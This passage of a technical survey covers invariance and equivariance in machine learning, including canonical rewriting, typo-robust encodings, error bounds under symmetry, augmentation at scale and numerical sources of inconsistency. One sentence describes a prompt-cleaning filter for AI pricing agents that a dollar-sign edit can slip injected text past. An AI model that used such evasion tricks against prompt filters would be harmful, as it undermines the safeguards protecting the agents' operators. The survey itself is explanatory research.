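2. not (A and B) → (not A) or (not B)
3. not (A or B) → (not A) and (not B)

A program applies the rules wherever they fit until none fits. For example, rule 2 turns "not ((not paid) and late)" into "(not (not paid)) or (not late)", and rule 1 turns that into "paid or (not late)".

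A set of rules *terminates* if this process always ends. Here, each step either removes two "not"s or replaces one "not" in front of a compound condition with "not"s in front of its smaller parts, which can't go on forever. The rule "A and B → B and A" doesn't terminate, because the program can keep applying it to its own result. To ignore the order of conditions, a program has to sort them instead.

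Rules are *confluent* if, whenever a text can become two different texts, further rewriting can make the two identical again. For rules that terminate, it is enough to check the places where two rules overlap. One overlap here is "not (not (A and B))". Rule 1 turns it directly into "A and B". If we start with rule 2 instead, we get

not ((not A) or (not B)) → (not (not A)) and (not (not B)) → A and B.

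The other two overlaps, "not (not (A or B))" and "not (not (not A))", also work out.

If the rules terminate and are confluent, every text has exactly one final form, and any two texts connected by the rules have the same final form. Suppose a single step turns x into y. Any final form of y is also a final form of x, and x has only one, so x and y have the same final form. Two connected texts are linked by a chain of such steps, some forwards and some backwards, so every text in the chain has the same final form. This holds even if the rules have no inverses.

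Two sensible rules can fail this test. Let one sort independent statements alphabetically and the other rename variables v1, v2 and so on, in order of appearance. Starting from "b = 1; a = 2", the result depends on which rule goes first:

- Renaming first gives "v1 = 1; v2 = 2", which is already sorted.
- Sorting first gives "a = 2; b = 1", and renaming then gives "v1 = 2; v2 = 1".

Neither rule can change either result further. Always renaming first gives each input a single result, but equivalent inputs can still get different results: "a = 2; b = 1" becomes "v1 = 2; v2 = 1", while "b = 1; a = 2" becomes "v1 = 1; v2 = 2". *DoAtlas-1* (2026), which standardizes the results of clinical studies, relies on a fixed priority among its rules in its proof, so the proof shows that each input has one result but not that the rules are confluent. One way to fix the example is to ignore variable names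 when sorting, which puts "b = 1" before "a = 2" in both programs.

A canonicalizer can also stop too early. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) describes a filter that cleans the prompts of AI pricing agents with a series of text substitutions. Removing the dollar sign from "Market $signal:" can create a phrase that the filter recognizes only on a second pass, so c(c(x)) can differ from c(x).

### Typos and robust encodings

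Typos don't define an equivalence relation, because the same typo can come from different words. "Aet" could be a slip for "at" or "abet". In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) handle this by grouping words into clusters and replacing each word with the most frequent member of its cluster. They then train an ordinary classifier, BERT, on the encoded sentences.

In this threat model, an attacker can change every word once, by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or by swapping two neighbouring letters. Each word's first and last letters have to stay the same. This allows 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable".

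The simplest clustering puts two words together whenever they share a possible typo, and repeats this until no typo connects two clusters. Every typo of a word then has the same code as the word. But the clusters can become too large. "At" and "abet" share the typo "aet", and "abet" and "about" share "abut", so "at" and "about" get the same code even though they share no typo.

Jones and colleagues therefore balance two aims. *Stability* is high when the typos of each word lead to few different codes, and *fidelity* is high when different words keep different codes. Merging two words with frequencies p and q lowers the fidelity measure by 2pq/(p + q), which is at most twice the frequency of the rarer word. Merging the rare word "abet" with "at" therefore reduces fidelity only slightly, while merging the common words "at" and "about" reduces it much more. Their algorithm starts with every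 word in its own cluster and repeatedly makes the merge that most improves a weighted sum of the two measures.

Some words then have typos that lead to several codes, so different versions of a sentence can have different encodings. However, a program can list every encoding that an attacker could produce. If three words in a sentence can each end up with two codes, there are 2³ = 8 encodings. If the classifier is right on all eight, no allowed combination of typos can make it fail. All allowed combinations of typos led to the same encoding for 66% of the movie reviews in the tests and 25% of the examples in RTE, a set of logical inference problems. Jones and colleagues counted a sentence as a failure if it had more than 10,000 possible encodings, which was true of only 0.009% of the test examples.

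The table gives average accuracy over six language tasks. The attack is a limited search for harmful typos. Guaranteed accuracy is the share of sentences that the classifier gets right for every allowed combination of typos.

| System | No typos | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | |
| Typo corrector and BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | |
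| Largest clusters and BERT | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Balanced clusters and BERT | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The balanced clusters reduced accuracy on clean text by 10.1 points. Newer language models handle many typos without help, but *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that their performance still drops sharply when typos are very frequent.

### Clusters of synonyms

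Jones and colleagues note that the framework extends easily to attackers who replace words with synonyms. The enumeration does extend easily, but long chains are a bigger problem for the clusters. "Difficult" is a synonym of "hard", "hard" of "firm", and "firm" of "company", so if all synonyms must share a code, these four words do too. If that code is "hard", "the company failed" becomes "the hard failed".

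Cutting the chain in the middle gives the clusters {difficult, hard} and {firm, company}. A "hard mattress" and a "firm mattress" then have different codes, so a program has to run the classifier on both to check whether it treats them alike. Typos also produce chains, but many of these run through rare words such as "abet", so cutting them does little harm. Cutting a chain of synonyms affects more sentences, because common words tend to have many senses.

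### The limit for programs

For code, the broadest equivalence is behavioural, where two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every input. No computable canonical form captures it exactly. Take any program P and any input w, and consider two programs that each receive a number n:

- Q runs P on w for n steps, and returns 1 if P has finished by then and 0 otherwise.
- Z always returns 0.

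Q and Z behave identically exactly when P never finishes on w. If a program could compute a canonical form c that is the same for two programs exactly when they behave identically, we could compare c(Q) with c(Z) to decide whether P finishes on w. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every P and w, so no program can compute such a canonical form.

Every computable c must therefore give different outputs for some programs that behave identically, or the same output for some that behave differently. Canonical renaming and sorting make only the first kind of error. A canonicalizer can also delete code that has no effect, although no program can find all such code. Pei and colleagues exclude these deletions from their groups because a deletion has no inverse.

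A designer can also restrict the language so that equivalence can be checked. Bindschaedler's method accepts only queries that compute simple summaries of a single main table, and sends all others straight to the database. Only 14 of the 99 query templates in one standard benchmark qualified.

### Rewriting by a language model

No list of rules covers everything people type, so a language model could instead rewrite each prompt in a standard form before another model answers it. The proof of invariance still applies whenever two rewritten prompts are identical, but nothing guarantees that the first model will rewrite equivalent prompts identically.

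Putting inputs into a common form can make models much more consistent. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims. Some prompts gave the chance of a good outcome, such as 60%, and others gave the equivalent 40% chance of not achieving it. The models' recommendations ("yes", "no" or "uncertain") changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. In a smaller test with three of the models, expressing the probabilities in a common form reduced this rate from 34.2% to 6.7%.

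Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite logical arguments as sentences such as "All A are B", and a fixed program then decided whether each argument was valid. This method judged 100% of the English test arguments correctly, compared with 98.4% when the language model judged them directly. The program's answers are reliable only if the rewriting is accurate. Accuracy was 90.6% in a harder test with several languages and irrelevant extra sentences, where the language model sometimes chose an irrelevant sentence as a premise and the program then judged the wrong argument.

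Converting plain-language questions to a canonical form is less reliable. Bindschaedler also had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, translate such questions into the canonical form used for SQL. It was right on 44% of 63 deliberately ambiguous questions and on 51% of 150 questions written by people for another benchmark. Many of the wrong forms were valid queries, so a format check could not catch them. Accepting only translations with a confidence score of at least 0.5 raised the share of correct ones to 77% but left only 37% of the ambiguous questions.

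*Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) distinguishes accuracy, the probability that a request receives the right label, from consistency, the probability that two requests with the same intent receive the same label. Canonicalization depends on consistency. If a program gives every email request the same wrong label, an AI agent can still reuse the plan it stored for an earlier email request, but it often can't if the labels vary. In Basu's test, a small classifier that sorted real requests into 20 types was right 55% of the time and also gave requests of the same type several different labels.

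Canonicalization guarantees invariance only if it rewrites equivalent prompts into text that matches character for character. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) compared language models' verdicts on the same material when the instructions differed only in wording. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, repeating identical instructions gave an agreement of 0.89. When the instructions were reworded, agreement ranged from 0.0 to 0.7, even though a standard measure rated the versions 0.92 to 0.95 similar.

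Exact matches are hard to achieve on long texts. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), the best model modernized the spelling of Early Modern English texts with 98% accuracy, but it also changed proper names it was instructed to preserve. If a rewriter gets 98% of words right and its errors are independent, about 13% of 100-word passages will have no errors.

Language models may not settle on one form even for a single text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase their own output 15 times in a row. The texts tended to alternate between two versions, so each resembled the one two rounds earlier. This is only indirect evidence, because the prompts asked for paraphrases rather than a standard form, and the models date from 2024. A designer can test a rewriter for the same fault by running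 it on its own output, which should not change if it is already in canonical form.

To get a proof, the designer can use the language model only in advance, for example to propose a table of phrases and their standard forms. A person corrects the table, and an ordinary program applies it to each input. The model that answers is then provably invariant to the variants in the table, but not to any other wording.

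## What exact symmetry does to accuracy

Building in a symmetry restricts which functions a model can compute. The effect on accuracy depends mainly on whether the transformed copies of an input are equally likely and have the same right answer. If both are true, group averaging can't increase a model's squared error.

### Splitting a model into two parts

Any model f that returns numbers is the sum of its group average F and a remainder a = f − F. F is invariant, and a averages to zero over the transformed copies of any input. Suppose two versions of a job application differ only in their gender words, and a model scores the first 0.8 and the second 0.4. Then F is 0.6 for both, and a is 0.2 for the first and −0.2 for the second.

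If t is the right answer and E is the average over all inputs, the squared error of f is

E(f − t)² = E(F − t)² + E(a²) + 2E[(F − t)a].

If t is invariant, F − t has the same value across each orbit. If the copies are also equally likely, a averages to zero over the orbit, so the last term vanishes and

E(F − t)² = E(f − t)² − E(a²).

Averaging therefore removes exactly the part of the error caused by treating equivalent inputs differently. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) prove in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* that the two parts are orthogonal in this sense for equivariant functions too, as long as the output transformations preserve length.

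If both applications deserve 0.8, the original model's errors are 0 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.08. The averaged model's error is 0.04 on both, which halves the mean, but it now gives too low a score to the application that the original model scored correctly.

The result also doesn't hold for classification accuracy. Suppose an orbit has three equally likely copies, and a model gives the right answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 on them, with the rest going to one wrong answer. The model is right on two of the three copies. The averaged model gives the right answer a probability of 0.43 on every copy, so it is wrong on all three, even though its squared error is lower (0.32 instead of 0.38).

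### When the right answer changes within an orbit

If equivalent inputs have different right answers, an invariant model must be wrong about some of them. Suppose two equivalent, equally likely inputs have true values of 0.9 and 0.5. The single prediction that minimizes the expected squared error is their mean, 0.7. Its squared error on each input is 0.2² = 0.04, which is the variance of the true values.

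Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove the general version. For an invariant model h,

error of h ≥ Σ P(orbit) × (variance of the true values within the orbit), summing over all orbits.

The variance weights each copy by how often it occurs. If the copy worth 0.9 is three times as common as the other, the best single prediction is 0.8 and the error is 0.03. Plain group averaging weights the copies equally, so even if the original model is perfect, the averaged model predicts 0.7 and has an error of 0.04. For equivariant outputs, the same bound holds for the values after the transformation on each is undone, again if the transformations preserve length.

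For classification, an invariant model does best by giving each orbit its most common label. Every input in the orbit with another label is then an error, so

error rate of h ≥ Σ min P(inputs in the orbit whose right label is not y), summing over all orbits,

where the minimum is over the labels y. Suppose two inputs with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3 belong to the same orbit but have different labels, and all other orbits have only one label. The error rate is then at least 0.3. A sufficiently flexible invariant model can reach this bound.

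Wang and colleagues tested the bound on printed digits with a network that was invariant to quarter-turns and reflections. Turning a 6 upside down gives a 9, so the network should get about half of the sixes and nines wrong, which is 10% of all digits. It recognized 63% of the sixes and 76% of the nines, and its overall accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network. The invariant network did slightly better than the bound allows, probably because an upside-down 9 doesn't look exactly like a 6 in every font.

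In another test, a robot had to either stack two objects or sort them to the left and right. Mirroring the scene is a symmetry of stacking but not of sorting, because it would put the sorted objects on the wrong sides. If a fraction c of the tasks is stacking, the bound limits a mirror-symmetric policy to a success rate of 0.5 + 0.5c, and the measured rates were close to that.

Language has the same problem, which probably contributed to the rise in GPT-2's perplexity when EquiLM averaged over gender words.

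### Copies that never occur

Wang and colleagues call a symmetry *correct* for an input if the input's transformed copies occur in practice and have matching answers, *incorrect* if the copies occur but the answers conflict, and *extrinsic* if the copies never occur, such as upside-down photographs in a collection of upright ones.

An extrinsic symmetry doesn't force a sufficiently flexible model to make errors, but averaging an existing model over that symmetry can still reduce its accuracy. This happened on SCAN, where the swapped copies were commands the LSTM had never learned to translate.

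*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) suggests that an extrinsic symmetry may even help a network learn. Wang and colleagues show that it can also make the task harder. In their example, four points in space belong to two classes, one above a plane and one below it, so a linear classifier can separate them by height. A classifier that is invariant to reflection in the plane can't use the sign of the height. No line separates the classes in the other two coordinates, so a linear invariant classifier gets at most three of the four points right.

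The same thing happened to the robot when the left and right sides of its workspace were different shades of grey. The shades made mirrored scenes distinguishable, so a mirror-symmetric policy could in principle have sorted perfectly. But it succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary policy.

### Facts that differ between groups

These bounds also apply to demographic word swaps. Suppose the lifetime risk of a disease is 12% for women and 0.1% for men, which is roughly true of breast cancer. A model that is invariant to the swap has to give both the same number. If half the questions are about women and half about men, the number with the lowest mean squared error is about 6%, which is half the true risk for women and sixty times the true risk for men. Its mean squared error against the true risks is only 0.0035, even though it would mislead everyone who asked.

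Similar errors occur with facts about people who hold an office. In 2010 the king of Spain was Juan Carlos and the queen was Sofia. If [king, queen] is on EquiLM's word lists and the names are not, each name must be as likely after "In 2010 the king of Spain was" as after "In 2010 the queen of Spain was". The probabilities of the two names can't add up to more than 1, so the model gives the right name at most half the time, averaged over the two prompts.

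Adding the pair [Juan, Sofia] to the lists would solve this, because the right answer would then swap along with the question. But the two words in a listed pair must be equally likely after a neutral prompt, so EquiLM would continue "The capital of Bulgaria is" with "Juan" as often as with "Sofia".

The obvious remedy is to exempt such contexts from the symmetry. The decomposition above shows which contexts to exempt. Suppose the copies are equally likely, and split the right answer t into its own group average T and a remainder b. Then

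error of f = E(F − T)² + E(a − b)²,

error of F = E(F − T)² + E(b²).

Averaging helps only if the model's difference between copies, a, is further from the true difference, b, than zero is. For two copies, this means that the model either gets the direction of the difference wrong or makes it more than twice as large as it really is. If a model estimates the risk of a disease at 10% for women and 1% for men, and the true difference is close to that, averaging makes the model worse. If a model scores otherwise identical applications 0.8 and 0.4 when they deserve the same score, averaging makes it better.

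Each exemption removes the guarantee for the prompts it covers, which may include some where the guarantee matters. A rule that exempts every text mentioning pregnancy would allow correct answers about drug doses, but it would also exempt a job application that mentions maternity leave, where unequal treatment is especially likely. Anyone who knows the rule could also turn off the symmetry by mentioning pregnancy.

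The exemption rule must also be invariant. If it exempts texts containing "mother" but not texts containing "father", one copy of a loan application receives the original model's score and the other receives the average, so the two scores can differ. Exempting a text whenever any of its copies meets the criterion fixes this particular fault.

The decision also requires knowing the true difference, which people often disagree about. In a program that ranks job applications, swapping an applicant's gender should rarely change the right answer, so a strict symmetry without exemptions loses little accuracy. In a medical assistant, so many right answers depend on sex that the exemptions might cover much of its work.

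### Fewer training examples

When the symmetry is correct, a model can learn from less data because it doesn't have to learn the symmetry. Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the gain exactly for linear regression. The inputs are lists of d independent, normally distributed numbers with variance 1, the right answer is a linear function with the symmetry, and the training answers contain random noise with variance σ². With n > d + 1 training examples, averaging the least-squares fit reduces its expected squared error by

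σ² (D − D_sym) / (n − d − 1),

where D is the number of free weights in an unrestricted linear function and D_sym is the number that remain when the function must have the symmetry.

If the answer depends on ten numbers but not on their order, then D = 10 and D_sym = 1, because all the weights must be equal. The ordinary fit has an expected error of 10σ²/(n − 11) on top of the noise, and averaging removes nine-tenths of it. To reduce this error to 0.1σ², the ordinary fit needs 111 examples and the averaged fit needs 21. A model restricted to functions of the sum from the start needs 12.

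The formula holds only if the group preserves lengths, as reordering does, and the symmetry is exact. Without noise, the gain is zero once there are at least d examples, because ordinary least squares already finds the exact function.

For more general models, Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, prove a worst-case bound on the error from limited data. With n training examples of d-dimensional data, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). A group of dimension k reduces the dimension in the bound to d − k, which improves the rate to n^(−1/(d − k)). The group of rotations in three-dimensional space has dimension 3, so for ten-dimensional data, halving the bound takes 2⁷ = 128 times as much data instead of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times.

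### How much symmetry to impose

Petrache and Trivedi also study models that have only part of a symmetry. Let λ be the share of the group to which the model is symmetric, and let ε be the deviation that it may show even for those transformations. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the symmetry, their bound on the total error has the form

2ε + max(Cλ^(1/m) − ε, 0)² + C₁ / √(nλ),

where m is the dimension of the group and C and C₁ are constants. (This is the version for a finite group and enough data.) The middle term is the cost of forcing symmetry on answers that may lack it, and it grows with λ. The last term is the error from limited data, and it shrinks as λ grows. A moderate amount of symmetry can therefore give the lowest bound.

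Petrache and Trivedi set both constants to 0.04 in an illustration. With those values and with ε = 0 and m = 1, the bound is lowest when the model is symmetric under about a third of the group for 10,000 training examples, and under 13% of it for a million. The fraction that minimises the bound falls as the training set grows.

Petrache and Trivedi take this as confirmation that a model does best when its symmetry matches that of the data, but their final formula shows less than that. C depends on how quickly the right answer can change, not on how far it departs from symmetry, so the formula can favour partial symmetry even when the right answer is perfectly symmetric. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the error, and its proof doesn't cover groups of reorderings, so it doesn't apply to reordering answer options.

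### Built-in symmetry against training at scale

An ordinary network can also learn a symmetry through *data augmentation*, or training on transformed copies of the examples. Supporters of this approach often cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computing power eventually overtake methods with built-in human knowledge.

The best-known example is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs system that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. AlphaFold 2 had equivariance built into its architecture. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that they dropped it because the architecture didn't need invariance or equivariance to rotations and shifts, and leaving them out made it simpler (quoted in Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026, *Rotational Equivariance in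 Machine Learning*). AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can do without the symmetry, but not that the symmetry would have made it less accurate. The architecture no longer guarantees that rotating the coordinates it works on will rotate its prediction in the same way.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections. Both were trained on simulated scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide, and had to predict where each object would be a moment later. Both already ignored the order of their inputs, so the comparison concerns only the geometric symmetries.

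They varied the training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The error of both models fell steadily as compute increased, and the equivariant model's error was about half the other model's at every level of compute. The fitted curves approach each other slowly and would cross at around 10²⁷ operations, but that is far beyond the tested range, and the difference in slope is within the uncertainty of the fit.

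Brehmer and colleagues then kept compute fixed and reduced the number of different training examples. The ordinary transformer fell far behind, but with data augmentation it caught up when it could train on the same examples thousands of times. Its lower error is still an average over test scenes, and nothing proves that it predicts the same collision when a particular scene is rotated. The comparison covers only one task and measures compute in theoretical operations, and models with equal counts could differ tenfold in actual training time.

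A year later, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage can grow with scale. They trained networks on up to 34 million molecular structures to predict energies and forces. The error was roughly proportional to C^(−γ), where C is the training compute, and the exponent γ depended on the architecture:

| Network | How it handles rotations | Exponent γ | Error left after ten times the compute |
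|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | no built-in symmetry | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | equivariant vectors | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | more detailed equivariant features | 0.403 | 40% |

Augmentation did not change the plain network's exponent. In a test with 1% of the data and 100 passes over it, augmentation prevented overfitting and restored the exponent of 0.14, but the gap to eSEN kept growing. Adding five rotated copies of each example to the training loss took six times the computation and also left the exponent unchanged. The plain network can still give a molecule a different energy after a rotation, although rotating a molecule cannot physically change its energy.

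Symmetry may not fully explain these exponents, because the networks also differ in other ways, such as how many atoms can jointly determine a message between two atoms. The dimension argument predicts hardly any change, because the positions of 50 atoms have 150 coordinates and rotations remove only three. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh say there is still no theory of the effect. They also excluded plain transformers, which were unstable when scaled up on this task, and their largest models had to fit on a single graphics processor.

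Lippmann and Hamprecht call the evidence conflicting. They point to experiments with canonicalization in which the symmetric models improved faster as data increased, but augmented models were more accurate when data was scarce. This contradicts the usual expectation that built-in symmetry matters most for small datasets. Equivariant networks can also be harder to train and run less efficiently on standard hardware, so lower error for the same number of operations may not mean lower error for the same compute time.

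### What augmentation learns

Average accuracy doesn't measure how closely a trained network respects the symmetry. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* by comparing a small transformer's predictions for 3D shapes and their transformed copies. The transformer learned rotations, shifts and changes of size from relatively few augmented copies. Combinations of them were harder to learn, and transformations that change angles, such as stretching in one direction, were harder still, even with many copies.

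For the basic transformations, some of the learned invariance carried over to larger shifts and size changes than those seen in training. Santos-Escriche and colleagues found a likely mechanism for rotations. Attention scores depend on products of pairs of vectors, and a network can learn to use the products that rotations leave unchanged. But its weights do this only approximately, so the mechanism doesn't prove that the network is invariant.

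Learned invariance doesn't always carry over to new data. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measures equivariance in 410 image classifiers. They were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on images unlike the training data. More data, larger models and better training reduced the equivariance error more than an architectural change designed to reduce it.

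Networks can also learn a symmetry from data without deliberate augmentation. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, a 2026 study of simulated fluid flow, networks became more equivariant as the number of training examples grew, with or without augmentation. The effect was stronger in the middle of the channel than near its wall. This fits the idea that turbulence contains similar patterns in many orientations, while the wall singles out a direction.

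For least-squares fitting, *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* (2026) shows that the deviation from symmetry is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of randomly chosen transformations, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), a network with built-in rotation symmetry deviated from that symmetry by less than a millionth, due to rounding. A network trained on rotated copies levelled off at a much larger deviation and did measurably worse on 288 tasks in which each output affects the next input.

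Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026) explain in *Data Augmentation* how augmentation can nevertheless give the full gain in accuracy. They study estimators that fit a weighted sum of r fixed functions, of which only an r_inv-dimensional part is invariant. Without augmentation, the expected squared error is proportional to r/n. Augmenting with every transformation in the group averages out the noise in the non-invariant part, so the error becomes proportional to r_inv/n.

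A random sample of m transformations reduces the noise in the non-invariant part by a factor of about m but does not remove it. The total error is then roughly r_inv/n + r/(nm), and the second term is no larger than the first once m is at least r/r_inv. With 1,000 functions and a ten-dimensional invariant part, about 100 random transformations are enough, up to a constant factor, even if the group is infinite. A sample larger by a logarithmic factor works for every target function at once.

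This result concerns the average error on data whose distribution has the symmetry, and it doesn't guarantee equal outputs for equivalent inputs. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that if the functions are varied enough, exact invariance requires the whole group, as it does when averaging a finished model. *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* obtains exact invariance from well-chosen transformations, but for linear models, which are probably too simple for that proof to apply.

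## Where the proof stops holding in running code

The proofs in the earlier sections apply to mathematical functions, but a deployed model is a program that only approximates one. The program rounds its numbers, splits text into tokens, samples words at random and receives prompts that other software has assembled. Any of these steps can make a provably invariant model treat equivalent inputs differently.

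### Sums that depend on their order

Deep Sets, attention and group averaging all need a sum that doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A computer rounds after each addition, so its sums can depend on the order. Language models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

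- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078125 than to 1, so the result is 1.0078125.
- Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

If these numbers are the contributions of three answer options to an attention layer, the total depends on which option comes last. Swapping the first two never changes the total, because a + b equals b + a even after rounding.

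Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, prove that when a transformer without position encoding adds from left to right, swapping the first two inputs is the only reordering that never changes its output. For any other reordering, some choice of weights makes the output change through rounding errors alone. The theorem that attention ignores order therefore holds for real numbers but not for floating-point numbers. The proof uses weights chosen to produce this effect, and rounding is unlikely to affect a trained model as much, but its results still vary slightly when the inputs are reordered.

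Rounding also weakens the universality theorems. In bfloat16, repeatedly adding 1 stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. Park and colleagues use this effect to prove that, for inputs of 1,152 tokens or more, a bfloat16 transformer can't represent every order-equivariant function.

Egressy and Stühmer trained Set-LLM in bfloat16 but call 32-bit precision crucial for the evaluation, because reordering the options changes the order of the low-level calculations and the small rounding errors add up from layer to layer. They saw no inconsistencies in 32-bit arithmetic, though it makes the model slower by a constant factor. Its rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller than bfloat16's, but they are not zero. For example, the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 still depends on the order of addition in 32 bits.

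Canonicalization avoids this rounding problem because equivalent prompts become the same text before any arithmetic starts. Averaging over a two-way swap is also safe if each run is repeatable, since two numbers have the same sum in either order. An average over 24 orderings adds the same 24 numbers in a different sequence for each equivalent prompt, which can change the rounded sum, so the program should sort them first.

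### The same prompt on a busy server

A language model can give different answers to an identical prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to batch size. A server handles several users' prompts together, and its software splits up long sums differently depending on the number of prompts, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The paper disputes the common explanation that the cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, citing a test in which a processor repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times and got exactly the same result each time.

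*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) measures how batching affects Qwen3-4B on 225 multiple-choice questions. Processing eight prompts at a time instead of one typically moved an option's score by 0.25, and by up to 1.75. It changed five or six answers, depending on how the program picked an answer.

Long answers amplify such differences. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, always taking the most probable word. On a set of competition maths problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 set-ups in bfloat16, and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. On a larger set of maths problems, the standard deviation fell from 1.04 points in bfloat16 to 0.12 in 32-bit arithmetic. Two of the runs diverged at a word where the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75%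 and 43.91% in one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in the other.

Tests of order sensitivity can therefore count changes that order didn't cause. Hanna and Feng found that GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer on a fifth of the questions at temperature zero, and that figure probably includes some of these changes. If the model's servers behave like those in the Qwen test, where under 3% of answers changed, they make up a small share of the total. Repeating each prompt unchanged would measure that share.

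### Swaps and the tokenizer

EquiLM swaps entries in the model's vocabulary, which are tokens rather than words. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) lists many forms of "he" in GPT-2's vocabulary and text, with and without a capital letter, a preceding space or attached punctuation. It therefore swaps sequences of tokens.

If a designer pairs only the lower-case forms of "he" and "she", the swap leaves "He is a doctor" unchanged, so the proof doesn't relate it to "She is a doctor". Averaging also treats the capitalized "He" as a neutral word, making it as likely after a sentence about a woman as after the same sentence about a man.

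A word and its counterpart can also have different numbers of tokens. If "king" is one token and "queen" is two, "que" and "en", swapping vocabulary entries can't turn "king" into "queen", because the swap sends each token to exactly one other token. Pairing "king" with "que" would turn "question" into "kingstion" if "question" also starts with the token "que". The coin-flip method described earlier avoids this problem because it swaps words in the prompt and in the finished answer, so the two versions can have different numbers of tokens.

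A well-defined swap can still produce a word that the model handles badly. *Tokenization Matters* (2023) scores how consistently models use a given pronoun. One model scored 96.8% for "he", 71.6% for "she" and 0.7% for the newer pronoun "xe". Fine-tuning raised the score for "xe" to 10.0% with the original tokenizer and to 26.8% with a modified one. Averaging over all three pronouns would give the poor predictions for "xe" a third of the weight.

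Reordering options can also change their tokens. GPT-2's tokens often include the space before a word, and reversing the list "(Nile, Rhine)" puts a space before "Nile" and removes the one before "Rhine". Set-LLM's proof assumes that each option keeps its tokens, so the program has to tokenize the options separately.

### From probabilities to text

The fairness theorem for EquiLM is about the model's probabilities, not the words a user sees. Basu and colleagues state that fixing the random seed makes the generated texts perfectly equivariant too. Whether this is true depends on how the program turns a random number into a word.

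A simple sampler lines up the words in vocabulary order, gives each a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, and picks the word whose stretch contains the random number. In the four-word example, EquiLM gave A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.35, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.30 after "A", and 0.15, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.30 after "C". The same random number should give the same word in both cases, with A and C exchanged:

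| Random number | Word after "A" | Word after "C" | Correctly swapped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00–0.15 | A | A | No |
| 0.15–0.35 | A | B | No |
| 0.35–0.55 | B | C | No |
| 0.55–0.70 | C | C | No |
| 0.70–1.00 | D | D | Yes |

The texts match only 30% of the time, although the probabilities are perfectly equivariant. Sorting the words from most to least probable solves this, because the order is then A, D, B, C after "A" and C, D, B, A after "C". Basu and colleagues' printed samples did match, probably because the only swapped words were "gay" and "straight", which are unlikely at most points in a text, so the stretches hardly moved.

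For an invariant model such as Set-LLM, the same seed is enough with either sampler, as long as rounding doesn't change the probabilities and the program draws the same random numbers. Yuan and colleagues warn that a different order of computation can change the sequence of random numbers even when the seed is fixed.

Always choosing the most probable word removes the randomness but can still produce biased output. After a neutral prompt such as "the doctor said that", EquiLM gives "he" and "she" exactly equal probabilities. If they are the most probable words, the program has to break the tie, and if it takes the earlier vocabulary entry, it will write the same pronoun every time. Every doctor in the output may then be a man. Any deterministic rule will make the same choice each time it gets the same prompt.

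### Clues to order in the surrounding text

A prompt template can bring back the order that the model's design removed. Lettered options, which Set-LLM's proof excludes, are the obvious case.

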